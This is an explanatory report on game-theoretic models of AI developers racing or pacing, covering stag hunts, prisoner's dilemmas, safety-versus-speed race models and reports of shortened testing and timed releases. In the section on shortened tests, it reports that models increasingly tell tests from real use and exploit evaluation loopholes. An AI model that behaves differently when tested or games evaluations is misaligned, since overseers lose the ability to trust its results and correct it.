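# How competition to deploy first affects whether AI developers race or hold back together

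## The choice developers face and the games used to describe it

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. Each gains from releasing a new system before its rivals do, but proper testing takes time, and a rival may release first during it. Economists and AI researchers study where this pressure leads using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The developers may all race, which here means advancing capability as fast as possible whatever the state of safety work. They may instead all hold back, or one may hold back while the rest race.

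The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing work on capability, without stopping it, so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Leaders of other American AI companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe an obstacle: each firm may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. They also recall Thomas Schelling's point that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome can end up restraining each other.

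### Releasing now or testing for longer

Suppose a developer has trained a model and could release it now, but its safety team wants six more weeks to check whether the model will help someone carry out a cyberattack and to repair the safeguards that failed in the first round of tests. The developer doesn't know what its rival will do. If the rival releases in week two, customers who were about to sign with the developer may choose the rival instead. If the rival also takes six weeks, the delay hurts the developer fairly little, since neither company loses ground to the other.

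A developer can hurry or wait at the training, internal use or deployment stage. Training is the computation that produces the model. Internal use means the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments for its successor. Deployment releases the model to customers. A company can delay deployment for months and still race, because it can use the unreleased model to help train the next one. It can also stop training and keep selling the models it has. Some dangers, such as misuse by customers, arise mostly after deployment, but a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do damage during internal use. Rivals see a deployment at once but may know little about what a company runs internally. Fudenberg and Koh include this gap in their model as a lag.

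### Payoffs, equilibria and two well-known games

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number for how good the result is for that player overall, so a developer's payoff includes profit, reputation and the chance of a disaster. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be an outcome that every player dislikes.

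The prisoner's dilemma is the famous example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested the game in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. Both get early parole if both confess, and both get token sentences if both stay silent. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both confess, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent.

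A two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates (the "temptation" payoff), second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium.

The stag hunt is a similar game but works differently. The philosopher Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes it from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could run off after a hare. In his version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium.

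Which equilibrium the hunters reach depends on what each expects the other to do. A hunter does better on average by hunting stag only if he thinks the chance that the other will join in is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both possibilities as equally likely, should hunt hare. Game theorists call hunting hare the risk-dominant equilibrium because it is the safer choice when each hunter is unsure of the other, although both would do better if they hunted stag together.

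Risk dominance can also affect which choice prevails over time. In the population models Skyrms discusses, players mostly choose the best response to the others' recent behaviour but occasionally switch at random. When such switches are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Skyrms calls this news pessimistic, but he also points to experiments in which people hunted stag despite the risk, and to models in which stag hunters learn to seek each other out and prosper.

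For AI developers, the two games differ mostly in whether confidence that a rival will hold back gives a developer reason to hold back too. It does in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the developer remains just as willing to rush, because it can beat a patient rival to market.

### One table, three outcomes

One table can represent both games. The payoffs below are illustrative and don't come from any published model. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test carefully or rush. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

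| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 + *b* |
| **A rushes** | 2 + *b*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two careful developers share the market at low risk and get 4 each. Two that rush also share the market, but with two badly tested systems in use, and get 1 each. A developer that rushes alone gets 2 + *b*. The 2 is higher than the 1 from rushing together because one badly tested system is less dangerous than two, and *b*, the prize for being first, is the extra gain from arriving before its rival rather than at the same time. The careful rival gets 0 because it loses the customers and still faces the danger the other developer created.

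It is an equilibrium for both developers to rush, whatever the value of *b*, because a developer that switches to being careful on its own drops from 1 to 0. It is also an equilibrium for both to be careful if *b* is below 2, because a developer that switches to rushing on its own then gets 2 + *b*, which is less than the 4 it already has. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful earns A 4*p* on average, and rushing earns (2 + *b*)*p* + (1 − *p*). When *b* is below 2, A therefore does better by being careful if *p* is greater than 1/(3 − *b*).

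With a small prize of *b* = 0.5, care is the better bet for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to be careful. If the rival is equally likely to be careful or to rush, care earns 2 on average and rushing earns 1.75. For every *b* below 1, the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both rush, and the careful one is risk-dominant.

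At *b* = 1.5 both equilibria remain, and two careful developers still get 4 each, more than either could get by rushing alone. But a developer now needs to be 67% confident that the other will be careful before care is worthwhile, a higher threshold than before. If the other is equally likely to rush or be careful, rushing now earns 2.25 on average and care earns 2. For any *b* between 1 and 2, rushing is risk-dominant, so two developers who would both prefer to wait can end up rushing because neither is sure enough that the other will wait.

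Once *b* exceeds 2, a developer does better by rushing even if it is certain the other will hold back. With *b* = 3, a lone rusher gets 5, the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma (5, 4, 1, 0), and mutual rushing is the only remaining equilibrium.

Unilateral restraint, slowing down with no assurance that the rival will do the same, is not an equilibrium at any *b* in this table, because the careful developer could always raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by rushing too. This result depends on how dangerous mutual rushing is. If two hasty releases were dangerous enough to make mutual rushing worth −1 to each developer instead of 1, a developer facing a rusher would do better to hold back and take 0. With *b* below 2, care would then be the best choice whatever the rival did. With *b* above 2, the game would become Chicken, named after two drivers heading straight at each other, and in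 each of its stable outcomes (leaving aside those in which the players choose at random) one side would rush and the other would give way.

Real developers release models again and again, which a one-round game leaves out. Skyrms gives an example in which repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, and players can cooperate until the other side defects and then defect for good. With *b* = 5 in the table and the same rule, two developers who start out careful earn 10 each over the whole contest, while one who rushes from the start against such a rival earns 8.5. Mutual care is then an equilibrium again, although so is both developers always rushing. This holds only if the rival can see the rushing and the contest continues afterwards. If the first company to arrive wins for good, there is no later round in which to punish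 it.

The other simplification is the number of players. Skyrms follows David Hume in holding that cooperation is harder for a thousand people than for two, because everyone has to trust everyone. Suppose *b* = 1, so that a developer needs at least a 50% chance that nobody else rushes to justify being careful, and suppose a single rusher spoils the outcome for the careful developers. A developer with one rival then needs 50% confidence in that rival, while a developer with four rivals who decide independently needs about 84% confidence in each of them.

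A description of a real situation in words rarely settles which range it falls in. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard two-player games. The model classified 604 of the risks as involving real strategic interaction, and each of those fitted three of the games on average. The paper links capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. In the table above, these are the same decision at different values of *b*, so much of the disagreement about AI races is about how large the prize for being first is.

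### From patent races to a shared hazard

Economists studied this kind of pressure long before AI, mainly in patent races, where several firms pursue one invention and the first to finish gets the reward. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, found that more competitors bring the discovery forward and that each spends more than is best for society. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that a market can produce research that is too fast. In the main model in Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), competitors try harder as the gap between them shrinks, and the leader tries harder than the follower. A follower with no hope of overtaking may not compete at all. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, described conditions under which a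 tiny head start drives a rival out, an effect economists call preemption.

Preemption also affects when firms launch. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) found that if the gain from adopting a new technology first is small enough, the best symmetric outcome, in which the firms adopt late, is an equilibrium. The table's *b* plays much the same role as that gain.

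Models of AI races add a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that falls on every developer, whoever causes it. The loser of an ordinary patent race loses the patent and the money it spent, and has no special reason to care how carefully the winner worked, but the loser of an AI race may also suffer from the winner's carelessness. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a model of this type to argue that the wish to finish first leads developers to sacrifice safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which self-interested firms pace themselves. The hazard gives each company a selfish reason for caution, since a disaster would end its own profits, but a company that is cautious alone gives up the prize and escapes only part of the danger.

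### Safety standards, speed limits and compatibility standards

One common proposal for changing the game is to set standards, a word that covers rules with very different effects. A safety standard is a requirement for testing, safeguards or audits that a model or developer must meet. For example, it might require outside experts to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons before the model is released. It does not cap the pace of development, so a company with enough testers can meet it and still train the next model as fast as its computers allow. A speed limit directly restricts how fast capability may advance, perhaps by capping the computing power used in any one training run. A compatibility standard is an agreed technical format that lets different companies' products work together, such as a common way for AI models to operate other firms' software.

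Companies agree on compatibility standards relatively easily because, once the others have adopted a format, a company usually gains by adopting it too. They disagree over whose format to use. Cobben and colleagues therefore classify standard-setting as a coordination game, in which players mainly want to match each other, and as a variant (the "battle of the sexes") in which they want to match but prefer different options. A safety standard may not give companies the same incentive to comply. If *b* is above 2, a developer gains by breaking the testing rule precisely when its rival keeps it. The fact that AI companies have agreed on a file format is therefore weak evidence that they would keep to a costly testing rule.

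Enforcement can make care the best choice whatever the rival does. In the game shown in the table, a regulator could achieve this by fining every developer that rushed, as long as the fine exceeded both 1 and *b* − 2. With *b* = 1.5, a fine slightly above 1 would be enough; with *b* = 5, it would have to exceed 3. But a standard can also change *b* itself. If large customers bought only from certified developers, the first company to earn the certificate would gain a new prize for being first, which would give developers another reason to race.

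A rule set early can reach developers before they have settled into rushing, a state that no developer can profitably leave on its own, but those who write the rule must do so before they know much about the systems it will govern. Which equilibrium do competing AI developers reach, racing or restraint? And does an early safety standard move them towards restraint, or does it leave the race as fast as before, or even faster?

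## The case that racing is the only stable outcome

In the table above, a large prize for being first makes mutual rushing the only equilibrium, unless rushing together is so dangerous that a developer would rather hold back when its rival rushes. The case that racing is the only stable outcome therefore has to explain why the danger doesn't make AI developers hold back. The usual argument is that the danger is shared, so a developer that expects its rival to rush anyway would lose the race by holding back without becoming any safer.

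### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A more capable team can therefore lose because it takes more precautions. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.4.

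The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety, *s*. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. In the example, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 40% if the abler team had won.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can have a high *e* without hating its rivals, for example if it is a company that would go bankrupt if it came second.

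Each team's capability, *c*, is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a number *μ*. Dropping precautions seldom changes who wins when *μ* is large, because the teams differ a lot in ability, but it can move a team ahead of most rivals when *μ* is small.

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. They also found that the race becomes riskier when teams know more.

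Because all the teams are in the same position, the equilibrium to look for is a single level of safety that everyone chooses and nobody wants to change. Each team then wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*:

- Its score rises by *ε*, which turns a loss into a win whenever it was trailing the best rival by less than that. The chance of this is *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, the probability that the AI works multiplied by the difference between succeeding and watching a rival succeed. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
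- In the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

If the gain is larger than the cost, every team cuts its precautions, and if it is smaller, every team adds to them. They stop where *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

and a probability of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*). This holds when *μ* is less than *en*. When *μ* is equal to *en* or larger, cutting corners never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

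Suppose two teams compete with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But one team can do better by lowering its safety to about 0.82. It then wins two races in three, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54 even though its AI has an 18% chance of causing a disaster. The other team's best reply is to lower its safety to about 0.70, the first then goes to 0.62, and the cuts continue towards 0.5, where neither team gains by changing its safety level. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25, half what it had when both were safe, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The teams get there through a series of cuts, each a sensible response to the one before, without ever deciding to abandon safety. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect.

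In a stag hunt, trust can bring developers to the careful equilibrium. In this model, each combination of *n*, *e* and *μ* has only one equilibrium in which all the teams behave alike, so if that equilibrium is dangerous, trust alone cannot bring the teams to a safer one. Even if every team promised to choose complete safety, each would gain by choosing slightly less.

### More teams and more enmity

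The table gives the probability of disaster at equilibrium when *μ* = 1.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Adding teams gives each one less reason to worry about its own carelessness, because it is less likely to win and release the system it made less safe. Its chance of winning falls from a half with two teams to a fifth with five. The gain from cutting corners stays the same, because the chance of being just behind the best rival is still *ε*/*μ*. Enmity increases that gain, because the more a team minds losing, the more it will risk to avoid it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing discoveries.

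The risk in the bottom left cell is zero because complete safety is the equilibrium for two moderately hostile teams. Even this well-known model of a race to the bottom therefore doesn't make racing inevitable. It supports the pessimistic view only when the number of teams and their enmity are large compared with the importance of capability.

It also assumes that precautions always slow development. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue that developing very advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. This assumption is plausible for long outside tests, but less so for work that makes a model reliable enough for customers to use. The teams also race only once, so none can respond in a later round to a rival that cut its precautions.

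### Why a larger disaster might not deter

One would expect a sufficiently terrible disaster to frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The system is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability *π*, and deploying it costs *I*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the system is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The payoffs are:

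Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player rushes if it would rather lead than follow. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves

(1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*

The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when they are compared. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), a threshold that does not depend on how bad the disaster would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

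For example, let *S* = 0, *π* = 0.8, *I* = 8, *V* = 20 and *D* = 100. The leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the follower's is −20, so leading is better by 8. If the disaster is twice as bad, with *D* = 200, the leader expects −32 and the follower −40, so leading is still better by 8.

If neither player ever deployed, both would get 0. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of *V* where a player prefers leading to following even though leading has a negative expected payoff. With these numbers, the region starts at *V* = 10, where leading becomes better than following. It ends where the leader breaks even, at (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which is 35 when *D* is 100 and 60 when *D* is 200. A worse disaster raises the upper end but not the lower end, so players deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of *V*.

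Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would raise the players' estimates of *D* but not slow them down unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could do that by imposing a penalty that only the deploying company pays, which would not cancel out, or by making the winner share the prize.

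### When the disaster counts after all

Tan's subtraction is correct, but it relies on the chance of disaster being the same whether a player deploys or waits. Write the two chances as *r*(deploy) and *r*(wait). The comparison between deploying and waiting then contains the term

−(*r*(deploy) − *r*(wait)) × *D*

which vanishes only if the two chances are equal. Tan makes them equal by supposing that when one player waits, the other deploys an equally risky system straight away.

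Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons shows this. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first keeps the peace and gets a payoff of about 0, so the damage from war counts only against striking and does deter. Tan attributes the difference to the AI leader facing no threat of retaliation. In the algebra, though, the difference arises because a developer that waits gets its rival's deployment instead of peace.

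Suppose instead that the rival's next move is uncertain. In Tan's model the probability of safety is *π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the research time, *λ* is how fast researchers learn and e here is the mathematical constant. If *π* is 80%, doubling the research time raises it to 96%. Suppose that if one developer waits, its rival deploys at once with probability *q*, and otherwise finishes the longer research, deploys and takes the whole prize. With *D* = 100, a developer expects a payoff of −20*q* − 4(1 − *q*) if it waits and −12 if it deploys now. Waiting is better if *q* is below 50%, even though the developer that waits never wins the prize.

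Waiting is better if *q* is below 75% when *D* = 200, and if *q* is below 95% when *D* = 1,000. The worse the disaster, the surer a developer must be that its rival will rush for rushing to be the better choice. *D* cancels out completely only when *q* is exactly 1.

Waiting can also lower the total risk when the rival rushes. Tan's game ends with the first deployment, but in a real market several companies deploy, and each system may add its own risk. If each carries an independent 20% chance of disaster, a second deployment raises the total risk from 20% to 36%. A developer that stays out avoids adding those 16 percentage points, which is worth 16 to it when *D* is 100 and 32 when *D* is 200.

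Tan also considers developers that differ in how safe they are, or think they are. Suppose a developer believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With *D* = 100, leading is better than following by 18 instead of 8, and with *D* = 200 it is better by 28. The danger gives the developer more reason to lead, because it thinks it is protecting the world from a less safe system. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though they can't all be right that their own company is the safest. If a developer instead thinks its rival's system is 90% safe, the effect reverses, and the developer does slightly better by letting the rival go first when *D* is 100 and much better when *D* is 200.

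In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the prospect of a worse disaster does make teams more careful. Each team chooses its own level of safety, so its choice changes the total risk. The model values winning safely at 1 and disaster at 0, so *e* is the loss from being beaten as a fraction of the loss from disaster. If the loss from disaster doubles and nothing else changes, *e* halves. With five teams and *μ* = 1, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of disaster from 80% to 60%. The two best-developed arguments that competition leads to recklessness therefore lead to different conclusions about whether fear of disaster helps.

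Tan's argument remains strong for a developer that is sure its rival will deploy at once no matter what the developer does. He discusses a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes developers before a race has begun, while his describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is a given. But a model that assumes the opponent's acceleration can't also show that the opponent has to accelerate. Whether real rivals would press on regardless depends on facts about them that algebra can't establish.

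People most often make the argument about China. Rendall and colleagues explain that a race between countries could be worse than one between companies, because regulation can sometimes stop companies from undercutting each other on safety, but no regulator has authority over states. They expect a race to leave less time for safety research, draw money away from it and encourage secrecy. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might come to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

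Yet Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race exists in the form many Americans describe. They write that China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the American technology industry does much of the lobbying to convince people otherwise. In the example above, American developers may be overestimating *q*. If China becomes convinced that the United States is racing, it may feel forced to race too, which could make the mistaken estimate correct.

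### Shortened tests and timed releases

If competition erodes safety as these models describe, we should see developers test for less time when rivals are close behind. They may also release earlier in response to a rival, but that is weaker evidence of eroded safety, because a company can change a launch date without changing how it tests.

The clearest case of shortened testing comes from OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving people only days to assess its models' risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and that the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources.

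The accounts of eight insiders are decent evidence that the testing period shrank, but weaker evidence of why. Both outlets presented the change in the context of OpenAI's race to stay ahead of competitors. That is a natural explanation, though the company may also have automated some of the work, or needed less time because it was testing a modest update rather than a new model. Separating these causes would require comparing similar releases made under heavy and light competitive pressure, and nobody outside the company has the records to do that.

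Shortening tests is also a bigger problem than it used to be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before deployment had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. So a week of testing probably reveals less about a 2026 model than it would have about GPT-4. The report also notes that most risk management is still voluntary, which leaves companies largely free to decide how long to test.

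The best-documented case of a release timed against a rival is GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to wide praise. Fortune (2025) reports that about two weeks later Altman sent OpenAI staff a memo declaring a "code red" and delaying other projects, including advertising, to put more resources into ChatGPT. Sun (2025) relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it up to 9 December to close the gap with Google. The model came out on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

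*OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, saying that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said that OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Some customers had already tried it for several weeks, so, as Kahn points out, OpenAI had finished it before Altman's memo. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before to focus staff on one goal.

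The two accounts are largely compatible. Google's release led OpenAI to change what its staff worked on, as the memo's instructions show. It may also have brought the launch forward, but by less than three weeks if OpenAI had planned to release the model before the end of December. Neither account shows that OpenAI would have spent those weeks on safety tests. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols.

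Several releases in 2026 came even closer together. On 5 February, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, minutes after Anthropic launched a competing one, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026). On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released models within three days, according to *Four AI Models in 72 Hours* (2026), a business blog post from The CODEW.

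Releasing a model within a week after a rival could easily be a coincidence. If a developer has three rivals, and each releases about one model a month at unrelated times, about half of the developer's own releases will come within a week after a rival's. On the same assumptions, the chance of launching within half an hour after a rival is only about one in 500, or somewhat higher because companies launch during working hours. So when two launches are minutes apart, at least one of the companies probably timed its launch around the other's. But a company can launch within minutes only if its model is ready, so the timing looks like a contest for attention and isn't evidence that either company cut its tests short.

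Other evidence from 2026 points the opposite way. In September OpenAI abandoned a launch over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released, and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). A company that deployed as soon as leading looked better than following would not hold back its best model.

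The employees Mills spoke to were not reassured and feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Her sources said the companies were debating whether to reserve their most advanced models for internal use, which would end the race to deploy them but not the race to develop them. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had also delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve its security.

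## The case that restraint can be stable too

Developers race in these models because of the payoffs, and payoffs can change. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, built on this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that competition can push companies to spend less on safety than they would like. They call this a collective action problem: every company would do better if all took care, yet each expects to gain by not doing so. But they argue that companies, customers and governments can make care the sensible choice for a company that expects it from its rivals. This would turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, which they consider easier to solve.

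### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues start from a table of payoffs like the one above and ask what would make a company more willing to take care. They find five factors:

- **High trust:** the company is more confident that its rivals will take care.
- **Shared upside:** care by everyone is worth more.
- **Low exposure:** a company that takes care alone loses less.
- **Low advantage:** a company that rushes alone gains less.
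- **Shared downside:** rushing by everyone is worse.

In the earlier table with *b* = 1.5, a developer had to be 67% confident that its rival would be careful before being careful itself was worthwhile. Raising the payoff from mutual care from 4 to 4.5 lowers that threshold to 50%. So does raising the lone careful developer's payoff from 0 to 0.5, cutting the lone rusher's payoff from 3.5 to 3, or cutting the payoff from mutual rushing from 1 to 0.5.

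With a larger prize (*b* = 3), trust alone no longer helps, because rushing alone yields one point more than mutual care. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium only if a larger shared upside or a smaller advantage from rushing closes that gap.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe product expensive for the company that sells it. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. The comparison suggests that an industry can escape such a race, but gives less reason to think it can do so without outside help. Even Askell and colleagues' example of successful self-regulation,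 the inspection body run by the American nuclear power industry, is backed by a government regulator.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends correcting false beliefs about rivals, doing safety research jointly, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high standards. Companies could do all of this and still compete on everything else. The paper acknowledges that its payoff table is crude, since real companies can take more or less care and may not agree on what counts as breaking an agreement. It also warns that very fast progress would make the contest more like a game played once, in which cooperation is harder to sustain.

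### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh replace the single choice with a contest in which two firms watch each other and choose their speeds at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so with time measured in years, a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year. Development costs nothing, so the danger is the only possible reason to slow down.

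The danger depends on a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. This threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) either stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing model remains too capable until the threshold catches up.

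Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *A*′ earns profits at the rate

exp(*αA* − *βA*′)

A small advance in a firm's own capability raises its profits in proportion to *α*, and the same advance by its rival lowers them in proportion to *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*. The race has no finish line, so a firm that falls behind earns less but can catch up, unlike the losers in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

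Fudenberg and Koh study two strategy profiles, which specify what both firms do in every situation. Under the racing profile, both always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance at speed *g*, so that capability grows as fast as safety. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until the threshold reaches them, and if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The firm ahead chooses the most profitable moment to stop and wait, which may be immediately, later or never.

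### What pacing and racing are worth

Suppose *α* − *β* = 0.10, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15, with a constant hazard *λ* above the threshold. The firms start at the threshold, each earning profits at a rate of 1 a year.

If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 a year without any danger. Discounted at 0.15, they are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. If both race, profits grow at 0.10 a year, but the hazard *λ* reduces their expected value just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is therefore worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *λ*), or 1/(0.05 + *λ*).

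| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 39% |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | 55% |

Firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together once the hazard exceeds 0.05. At that level, ten years of racing carries a 39% chance of disaster, so firms that care only about profit would accept risks that almost anyone else would find appalling. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to society.

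The table compares only payoffs. Mutual care also has a higher payoff than mutual rushing in a prisoner's dilemma, yet the players still rush. Fudenberg and Koh therefore derive two cutoffs to determine whether a firm would depart from pacing or from racing.

### The three regions

The cutoffs apply to the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make permanent racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard, which may grow. When the actual hazard is constant, the two are equal.

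| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), is 0.05 in the worked case, which is also the hazard at which joint racing and pacing have equal payoffs. A firm that races instead of pacing gains an extra 1 − *g* units of capability a year, each worth *α* − *β* if its rival keeps up. No rival can go faster than full speed, so a firm that races can secure at least the joint-racing payoff. Nothing can keep the firm from racing when that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing.

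Above the lower cutoff, a firm no longer gains by breaking ranks, because its rival sees the move and matches it at once. The firm ends up in a joint race instead of in the lead, and at a hazard of 0.08 its payoff falls from 10 to 7.7. This depends on the rival seeing the move in time, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while.

The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, comes from the case of a firm at the threshold with a small lead over a rival that always races. If the firm slows to speed *g*, it avoids the hazard while it stays ahead, but it gives up 1 − *g* units of capability a year. Each unit is worth the full *α*, since the rival will race whatever the firm does. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*.

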